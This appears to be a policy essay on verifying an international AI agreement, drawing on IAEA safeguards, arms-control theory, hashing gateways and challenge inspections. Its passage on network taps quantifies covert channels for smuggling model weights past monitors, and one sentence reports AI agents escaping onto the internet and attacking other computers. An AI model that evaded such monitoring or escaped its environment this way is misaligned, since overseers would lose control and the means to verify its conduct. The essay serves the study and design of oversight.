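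The samples proved that the declaration was false but did not show how much plutonium was missing. Two undeclared sites seemed likely to hold waste from the earlier batches, which would have helped inspectors work out the amount. The IAEA knew of the sites from American intelligence, including satellite photographs. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, a power it had rarely used. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal in June. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but inspectors never got the evidence they needed to check that estimate.

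North Korea had kept its extra plutonium secret for about three years, and inspectors discovered the lie within months of arriving. This was the best result of the four cases, and it depended on North Korea letting inspectors into the plant.

### How South Africa accounted for its bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them did not violate the treaty. The government dismantled the bombs, melted down the uranium and joined the treaty in July 1991. Membership obliged it to declare all its nuclear material, which it did, but it said nothing about the bombs until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them.

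Inspectors then had to confirm that South Africa had not kept a seventh bomb or the uranium for one. The government let them visit any site they asked for and interview people who had worked on the programme, and it gave them years of operating records from the enrichment plant. They could use the records to calculate how much enriched uranium the plant should have produced, then compare that with the amount in storage. The IAEA found no sign that anything was missing, although the government had shredded the weapons designs.

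No such calculation is exact. If records implied that a plant had made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, give or take 2 per cent, 20 kilograms could be missing undetected. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form as enough for one bomb. Baker mentions critics who think a bomb could need much less. South Africa's openness made the remaining doubt easier to accept, because inspectors could ask the people who had recorded the figures about any that looked odd.

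South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons without inspectors watching. Inspectors could clear South Africa within a few years because it had kept its production records and let its staff talk. Iraq had fewer records, a history of lying and a frightened workforce. The political setting was different too, since South Africa's government was giving up power and wanted better relations with the West.

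### The Additional Protocol

Baker finds that in fifty years no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility under the standard safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead, and the safeguards did not detect them. Inspections had evidently deterred cheating at the declared sites. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres would probably also lead states to cheat at secret ones.

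The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997 because of Iraq, was meant to close this gap. This further agreement is optional, but a state that signs it must declare more of its nuclear industry, including mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on nuclear sites. Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because a detailed lie gives them more to check. Syria told the IAEA that a large purchase of the mineral barite was for radiation treatment rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed a different use.

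Inspectors can also ask to enter these extra sites at 24 hours' notice, and at a declared facility they can sometimes demand access within two hours. They may also request access to any other location in the country, where they first take environmental samples, and look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, for example at a neighbouring site.

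The protocol does little to help inspectors decide where to go. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating undeclared facilities mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and Baker finds no case where the IAEA's own routine processes provided the first lead. In Syria, the tip arrived after Israel had bombed the building. The IAEA adds credibility, because a spy agency's accusation may be a mistake or a lie, while a sample taken by international inspectors is harder to dismiss.

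Clearing a country is slow even with these powers. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. The proportion was similar before the pandemic.

A challenge inspection also requires a government willing to request it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a database of 33 arms control treaties and argue that governments tend not to demand these inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. The problem would be worse in an agreement between the United States and China, where the suspect would be a great power. The paper proposes that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, but this requires data, and a hidden site would supply very little.

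Baker is fairly optimistic about AI because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can extend later. But the nuclear system improved after a war happened to expose a near disaster, and the text of the new protocol then took six years to produce. Chemical weapons inspectors can still use most of their 1997 procedures. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors might not have six years to learn from their first serious failure.

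### Programmes that nobody has found

All four cases are known because the secret came out. A programme that stayed hidden would not appear in the record, so the record makes concealment seem harder and shorter-lived than it is.

Baker lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound them not to. If every such programme had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public eventually, the true number would be about eight. If the chance were 50 per cent, the total would be about 14, and half of them would still be secret.

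He gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed hidden. The first is that states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on others knowing about the weapons. Of the ten states that have built them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. The second is that new leaders and changed circumstances have led governments to reveal old programmes, as in Brazil, Libya and Yugoslavia.

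The first of these reasons is weaker for AI. A government could use a model to break into computers, plan military operations or speed up its research without revealing that the model existed. It would have little reason to announce the model until it had a large lead, and perhaps not even then. The Soviet biological programme is probably a closer parallel than any nuclear one, since the government never meant to announce it and outsiders still do not know exactly how the military planned to use the weapons.

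The Additional Protocol has no known major failures, but it has barely been tested. Baker counts only one state, Iran, as having pursued a weapon while the protocol applied to it, and the IAEA did find traces of undeclared activity there. One detection is weak evidence that the protocol is reliable, because a system that catches only half of all cheats would have an even chance of catching the first one.

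### What AI leaves for inspectors to find

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive and because a state cannot make a bomb without one of them. Inspectors can count AI chips too, and far fewer companies can make them than can mine or process uranium, so chips are easier to track in that respect.

| What inspectors want to know | Nuclear evidence | AI evidence |
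|---|---|---|
| How much a country has | Records of uranium and plutonium, checked by measurement | Records of chip production and sales, checked by counting |
| Whether a site is active now | Heat, radiation and emissions from some plants | Heat and electricity use |
| Whether a site was active last year | Particles on surfaces, even after cleaning | Old satellite images, power records and computer logs |
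| When the work took place | Radioactive decay | Dates in logs, which the host may be able to alter |
| What the work was for | Degree of enrichment and type of plant | Code, models and logs, if the host provides them |
| Whether something is gone | A balance between what was made and what remains | A similar balance for chips, but none for copies of a model |

The methods for inspecting declared sites transfer well to AI. Nuclear inspectors measure a random sample instead of every container, and Baker suggests doing the same with chips by asking to see particular serial numbers. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site have gone missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample can stay about the same size whether the site has 20,000 chips or 100,000. Sampling cannot find chips or nuclear containers that were never on the list.

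The IAEA checks nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Even monthly visits would be far too infrequent for AI chips, because 10,000 diverted H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Verification would have to rely mostly on cameras or devices on the chips.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three of them at length. She attributes the agency's success to cross-checking three kinds of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources such as news, research papers and tips from other governments.

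The most feasible measure is a public database of open information on AI, which independent researchers could build without any government's permission. The IAEA's equivalent collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Voluntary reports from developers are the next most feasible, because many companies already publish some information about their models. A confidential inventory of all the hardware at each data centre is the least feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

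The inventory would do the most to expose missing chips. A public database would be much better at tracking companies that advertise their models than at finding a state project in a country with a controlled press. Krawec leaves thermal and radar images of data centres to future research, although they would be among the few sources that do not depend on what somebody chose to publish.

Inspectors in North Korea wiped surfaces with cloth to collect particles, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent to this environmental sampling for AI. A computation leaves no particles behind. Once the chips have been removed, an empty hall with strong power lines and cooling pipes could have held an ordinary data centre. If the chips are still there, they look the same whether they trained a forbidden model or served customers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with the nerve agent sarin,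 which has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to establish a violation. An AI agreement could reduce this difficulty by making any large undeclared cluster a violation in itself, as MIRI's draft and Plan A would.

The lack of samples also means that inspectors would need more access under an AI agreement. A government that admits an IAEA inspector to a suspect building under the Additional Protocol may have to allow little more than a few swabs, which reveal almost nothing about its other secrets. An inspector checking for AI chips would have to walk through the building, and might then ask to see what the chips had been running.

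An accident at a hidden AI project could leave evidence outside the site, as the anthrax did. If the project's agents got onto the internet and attacked other computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the victims would have records of the attack. Investigators might still argue for years over whose agents they were, and a careful government would keep its project off the internet.

Past computation is therefore hard to check unless somebody recorded it at the time. Baker mentions chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their own activity. Such a log could serve the same purpose as South Africa's plant records, but only for chips that had the feature before the work began. A government that had trained a forbidden model and then deleted it would be in a worse position than South Africa, because even if it showed inspectors every chip it owned and explained every hour of their use, they could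 not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model on a drive.

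## How much access governments would give to inspectors

South Africa let inspectors visit any site they asked to see, but few governments have been so open. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, writes in War on the Rocks that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than a figure derived from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

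As in the earlier search for hidden data centres, better leads might have helped more than extra visits. If better seismographs had cut a list of 100 suspicious events to ten, three visits would have had a 30 per cent chance of finding a single secret test, instead of 3 per cent. But each visit could also be used to spy, so Moscow had a reason to keep the number of visits low even if it planned no secret tests.

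### Why an honest government might refuse

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, leaves open why governments don't make cheating visible by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Without a deal, the first state arms to get better terms in their disputes, and the second may respond with its own build-up or a war. A deal would save both states these costs, and the monitoring state could use some of the savings to reward the other for complying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the reward is large enough to prevent secret arming if

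[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward a cheat loses when its cheating is discovered, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, then τ must be at least 44 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

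If spies and satellites provide a 44 per cent chance of detection, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If spies and satellites provide only 20 per cent, inspectors have to make up the difference, and they will learn other things there. They may see how to attack a base or notice that an army is short of ammunition. If this information becomes valuable enough, the monitoring state will do better by exploiting it than by keeping the deal. That possibility puts an upper limit on access, called the security requirement.

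To continue the example, suppose that the monitoring state would break the deal once its inspectors had learned secrets worth more than 10. If inspectors learn secrets worth 0.2 for each percentage point they add to the chance of detection, they can raise that chance to 70 per cent before this happens. Any level of access that gives a chance between 44 and 70 per cent would work. If they learn secrets worth 0.5 for each point, the limit is 40 per cent, which is below the 44 per cent needed, so no level of access satisfies both states, although both would prefer a deal.

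In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could give inspectors full access without harming its security. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

In the model, everyone learns at once when a state has successfully armed, because the state wants to use its new power in bargaining. This assumption fits AI badly, because a government with a secret AI model might keep quiet about it. If successful cheating always stayed secret, the minimum chance of detection in the example would rise from 44 to about 56 per cent.

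### Evidence from Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Most of the inspections that Iraqi officials obstructed in the 1990s involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or his Special Security Office. The office hid weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Saddam had a good reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he was hiding weapons.

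Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction and a navy needed years to finish one. They could not limit aircraft this way, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections would have helped, but Britain opposed them. Its military stocks were dangerously low, and it feared that if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

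The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is the most hopeful case. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own sensitive plants on those terms. In the second round, they proposed continuous access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections to inspections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength.

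This case supports the theory well because the states and the missiles stayed the same while the method of inspection changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds, so the new method may explain only part of the outcome.

It is easy to see a large data centre but hard to tell what kind of work it does. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that governments would more readily agree to limits on the number and size of data centres than to limits on what the chips compute. The hardest sites to get access to would be those that hold both AI chips and state secrets, such as the classified American AI clouds described earlier.

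### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that AI adds a feedback loop to this conflict. A government that fears spying restricts the data it gives to inspectors. The missing data leaves doubt about whether the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Inspectors then need more access to meet that standard, which increases the fear of spying.

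An AI system that searches monitoring records for a forbidden training run could also be used to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. It could combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored records years later, with tools that do not exist yet.

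AI is also hard to separate from ordinary business. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how states try to limit military technology without losing its civilian uses. Daley cites its comparison of missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can see and nothing else resembles, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons. An AI data centre falls between these two examples.

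Political opponents can also exploit real technical doubts. During the test-ban debate, scientists knew that an explosion in a big enough underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of the ban assumed that a cheating government could easily dig such a cavity, while supporters emphasised the difficulty. Daley expects similar arguments about what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly.

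Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They think sceptics at home can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them would also expose too many secrets. If they are right, an inspection method that reveals fewer secrets would weaken the sceptics. Daley expects such a method to slow the loop but not stop it.

### A data centre for private checks

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, describes how computers could check a government's secrets without showing them to inspectors. It concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, but that AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, would be much harder to regulate. Research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky. The table gives the report's assessment of several examples.

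| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
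| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These judgements are based on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The first two are that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. The other two are that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. If any of these assumptions proves wrong, verification should be easier. The report's political assumptions are less pessimistic, since its forecast for data centres depends on governments making a serious effort.

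The central proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The host country's data centre would give inspectors a hash of each record of its work but keep the records themselves. Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the host would encrypt the matching records and send them to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and were guarding together. Computers there would recalculate the hashes to check that the host had not altered the records, then test whether the work had followed the rules. Only the result would leave the building.

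Both sides would need to be sure that the test software only ran the tests. The host would want to read the code in case it leaked secrets, but inspectors would want to keep some tests private so that developers could not prepare for them. The report suggests developing ways to show that a private test does only what its owner claims, though it says these may never be perfect. It lists a practical plan for the neutral data centre as future research.

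The report suggests keeping military chips, whose location may itself be secret, in shipping containers, though it calls the idea highly speculative. Experts from both countries would inspect the chips at a joint facility and seal them in a container with monitoring equipment. The host could then move the container anywhere, and inspectors would receive a continuous signal showing that nobody had opened it. A rival might still find the container, for instance by setting off a small earthquake and timing when the sensors detected it. The container would also have to return to the joint facility for any repair that required opening it.

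### What network taps would record

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce trustworthy hashes, but a government may not trust a chip that a rival's companies designed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a gateway on the cables instead. All data entering or leaving a cluster would pass through the gateway, which would calculate hashes of the data and send only those to the inspectors.

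Data packets also carry addresses and other fields where the host could hide messages. The gateway would overwrite any fields whose values can be chosen freely with random numbers. To stop either side from choosing these numbers, each would commit to a value before seeing the other's, and a computer would combine the two. The gateway would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, so that the host could not encode messages in the gaps between them.

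An optical splitter would give the host a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the host could confirm that they were getting only hashes. The inspectors could watch the host's part of the device in the same way. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had supplied.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of records, as with counting chips. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in a thousand.

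The weakest point is the text that AI models produce. When inspectors repeat a computation, tiny differences in arithmetic can change some of the output. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 busy chips could leak about 40 million bits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Developers could prevent most of this leakage by using software that gives exactly the same output every time, as some already do.

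A host could also send signals by faking equipment failures, at about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow to copy a model, but it is enough to report the results of 1,000 experiments with yes-or-no answers. The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the cluster, but it does not prevent the work itself or limit what the host can secretly send in.

Nobody has yet built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Other engineers would still have to develop the system that repeats the computations, and security specialists would have to try to break the whole arrangement. The data centre would also need guards or sensors to stop data leaving by radio, through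 the power lines or on a portable drive.

Taps closer to the chips would reveal more about what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues say that every possible position for a tap has substantial problems. They also suggest using taps to fill most of a cluster's memory with known data and then retrieve it. A cluster that returned all the data promptly would have had little memory left for secret work.

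### How far the engineers answer Daley

Hashes deal well with Daley's worry about stored records, because even a much better AI system could not feasibly recover a training method from a hash. Inspectors could therefore keep the hashes for decades. The private checks are close to what he calls "filterability", the ability to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host confirm the separation. He says this remains unproven against a hostile state, and no system built so far has shown otherwise.

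The same conflict arises when inspectors want to know what a hash refers to. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a similar design, explains that in the simplest version a hash does not reveal what kind of file it covers. Inspectors would have to demand everything that passed through during a certain period. To ask for particular files, they would need a labelled list from the host, which would tell them more about how the site works.

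Errors could also force the host to reveal more. The draft expects automated checks to screen millions of computations a day. If five million checks a day each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing because of a hardware fault, inspectors would get about five false alarms daily. A host might then pass off real cheating as a fault. The draft proposes that the two sides agree in advance on steps for investigating a failed check, but leaves the details open. Each step would require more disclosure, so an honest host with unreliable equipment could end up revealing a lot.

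The Soviet missile plant shows that better monitoring can help both sides if it reveals less for each gain in detection. In the earlier numerical example, such monitoring would reduce the loss from each percentage point of detection from 0.5 back towards 0.2. Daley's argument is stronger against methods that collect more data and rely on promises to analyse it responsibly. He is also right that engineers cannot decide how much undetected cheating a government should tolerate. He recommends joint testing before governments take fixed positions. An international group of scientists did such testing for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but its work took two decades.

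### Challenge inspections at undeclared sites

Taps and private data centres work only at sites that inspectors know about. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared chips, and the Oxford report predicts that intelligence agencies would help find them. To confirm a tip, inspectors would need to enter a building that the host had never declared.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

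The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It then has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours, counted from their arrival, to let them in, so it may have about five days to prepare. While they wait, inspectors can monitor the exits and check departing lorries, but not staff or their private cars.

Once inspectors are inside, the host can protect unrelated secrets through a procedure called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computer screens, and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It can also let the inspectors choose a sample of rooms to see instead of showing them the whole building. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

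No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although inspectors have practised them in exercises. After chemical attacks in Syria, the organisation that enforces the convention sent special fact-finding missions instead. Nobody therefore knows how effective managed access would be against a government determined to hide something. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but governments also have reasons not to request inspections, even when the suspect has no powerful protector. A request may reveal an informant, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

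For AI, five days would be long enough to delete code and carry away copies of a model. Removing 10,000 chips would be much harder, because they would fill about 1,250 servers weighing more than 100 kilograms each. Challenge inspections would therefore be better at finding hidden chips than at discovering what the chips had done. If any large undeclared cluster were a violation, as in MIRI's draft and Plan A, inspectors would only need to find one, so the host could keep its screens off and its papers locked away during the search.

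Choosing rooms at random would work best against large clusters. If a building has 50 rooms and inspectors choose ten, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding chips that occupy one room, but a 69 per cent chance if the chips occupy five.

Managed access would also make refusals more informative. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a site hides a project, and that a cheating government would refuse entry 90 per cent of the time. If honest governments with military secrets would refuse 60 per cent of the time, a refusal should raise the inspectors' estimate only to 27 per cent. If managed access cut honest refusals to 10 per cent, a refusal should raise it to 69 per cent. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was strong evidence of cheating partly because laboratory samples had already contradicted its declaration.

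A government would probably insist on limiting the number of challenges, as Moscow did in 1963. In the earlier search example, seven visits a year to the 400 candidate buildings would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding the hidden project, so inspectors would need very good leads.

### Who would do the inspecting

A host government may care as much about the inspectors' nationality as about the rules of access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, a team at an Uppsala University research event, examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and inspectors came from an international institution in 5 per cent. In treaties with many parties, inspectors came from an international institution in 47 per cent of cases.

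After the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other agreements rely on an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The Uppsala figures, which came from a two-day event, show which arrangements past negotiators chose but don't measure which worked better.

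An agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow the two-party pattern, with each country inspecting the other's data centres. Each side would get evidence from people it trusted, but the fear of spying would increase. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral body could in principle provide assurance without exposing secrets, by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to believe that the body was impartial and free of spies, unlike the inspection teams in Iraq.

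All ten promises in the dataset not to interfere with satellites and other national surveillance appear in the older two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. An AI agreement could similarly forbid governments from disguising data centres or building them underground.

An international inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips takes much less expertise than judging code, so inspectors would be easier to hire under an agreement that relied mainly on chip counts, and they would learn fewer secrets.

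## Whether detected cheating would be punished

Suppose inspectors get enough access to find 50,000 undeclared chips in a disused factory. The government that hid them then has to worry about how the other parties will respond. In a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article called "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, complained that people debating arms control paid great attention to detecting violations and too little to what would follow. Iklé (1960), *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

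A government that plans to cheat also plans for getting caught. It may think that it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", in a passage quoted by Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*

Iklé divided military responses to violations into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty. If a rival secretly tests a nuclear weapon, for example, the injured country resumes its own tests. This is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than without the treaty. In a punitive response, the injured country treats the breach as a sign of hostile intentions and builds more weapons than it would have without the treaty. To make that threat believable, it has to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

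Governments could respond to cheating on an AI agreement by resuming frontier development, to restore the old situation, or by developing even faster, to punish the cheat. Both responses fit AI badly, because governments that signed out of fear of a race would be threatening to start one. Roberts describes a similar problem with biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and would not rebuild in response to a Russian violation.

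Iklé was also pessimistic about political penalties. He expected sanctions to worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and thought a government harmed by a violation might hold back to protect policies it cared about more. Forty years later, Roberts found many more treaties and compliance bodies, but few violators that had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Countries also tend to ignore breaches that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

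The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) describes four cases, including one of the better outcomes. In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar came down. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. This case was unusually easy because nobody could hide the radar or doubt its removal, and because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime.

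### How sure the accusers would need to be

Evidence about AI will usually be harder to interpret than a radar the size of a large building. Suppose that 10 per cent of governments suspected of cheating are doing so, and that a test catches 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 suspects, the test flags 90 of the 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 honest governments, so only 67 per cent of the flagged governments are cheating. If 2 per cent of suspects were cheating, that share would be 27 per cent.

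A second test of the same quality would raise the 67 per cent to 97 per cent if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests relied on the same informant or the same incomplete chip records, the second would add much less.

The accuser then has to convince others. Roberts reports that many American allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly because of the "yellow rain" accusations and the 1998 bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. But he also suspects that allies find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help impose a penalty.

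How much proof is enough depends on the penalty. Let q be the probability that the accused is guilty. B is what the penalty gains if the accused is guilty, after subtracting the cost of any reprisals, and W is what it loses if the accused is innocent. The penalty is worth imposing if

qB > (1 − q)W

which, if B is positive, means that q must be greater than W / (W + B). The values below are invented.

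| Penalty | B | W | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending shared benefits | 4 | 1 | 20 per cent |
| Broad sanctions | 5 | 5 | 50 per cent |
| Bombing a data centre in a country without nuclear weapons | 10 | 40 | 80 per cent |
| Bombing a data centre in a nuclear power | −5 | 55 | No proof is enough |

The last row assumes that reprisals by a nuclear power would add an average of 15 to the attacker's losses, whether or not the accused was guilty. With these numbers, a 67 per cent chance of guilt would justify sanctions but not bombing.

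Leaders who thought that a hidden project might kill everyone would place a much higher value on stopping it. If that value were 1,000 instead of 10, they would bomb a nuclear power's data centre on about a 5 per cent chance of guilt. The 10 per cent suspicion in the example would be enough for them to bomb before anyone had run the test. An honest government would have good reason to fear an agreement enforced by such leaders.

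It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. The UN Security Council is the last resort under the main weapons treaties, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. An AI agreement could instead let a council of its members decide, with no vote for the accused country. Neither country seems likely to let such a council authorise force against it, so each would probably decide for itself whether the other had cheated and use the council to win support from third countries.

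### Russia and the 1987 missile treaty

The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. They said that Russia was deploying the missile by 2017.

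The accusation was hard to prove because of an exception in the treaty. A country could test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a banned missile. The United States did not explain this publicly until November 2018.

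Russia said that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. It displayed the launch canister in January 2019, but this could not establish the missile's range. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving anything.

In December 2017, the United States put trade restrictions on two Russian companies. It announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty, won the support of its NATO allies that December, and withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested its own ground-launched cruise missile. This was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, and it came roughly eleven years after the first Russian test.

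Apart from Russia's conduct, the United States also wanted to withdraw because China, which had never signed the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned kind, so American commanders wanted some too. A threatened penalty is more believable when the accuser would benefit from it anyway, but the accused may then conclude that complying would not have prevented it.

### Iran, from Natanz to the strikes of 2025

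In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders exposed a second plant, which Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow.

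Iran had clearly broken the reporting rules, but its purpose was uncertain. Iran said it wanted fuel for power stations. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had run a nuclear weapons programme and halted it in 2003. Governments therefore agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about how dangerous Iran's activities were.

Iran increased its centrifuges from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013, despite sanctions and the Stuxnet computer worm, which broke about 1,000 of them. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium and accept wider inspections. In return, other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

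The deal also prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to protect Iran from renewed UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

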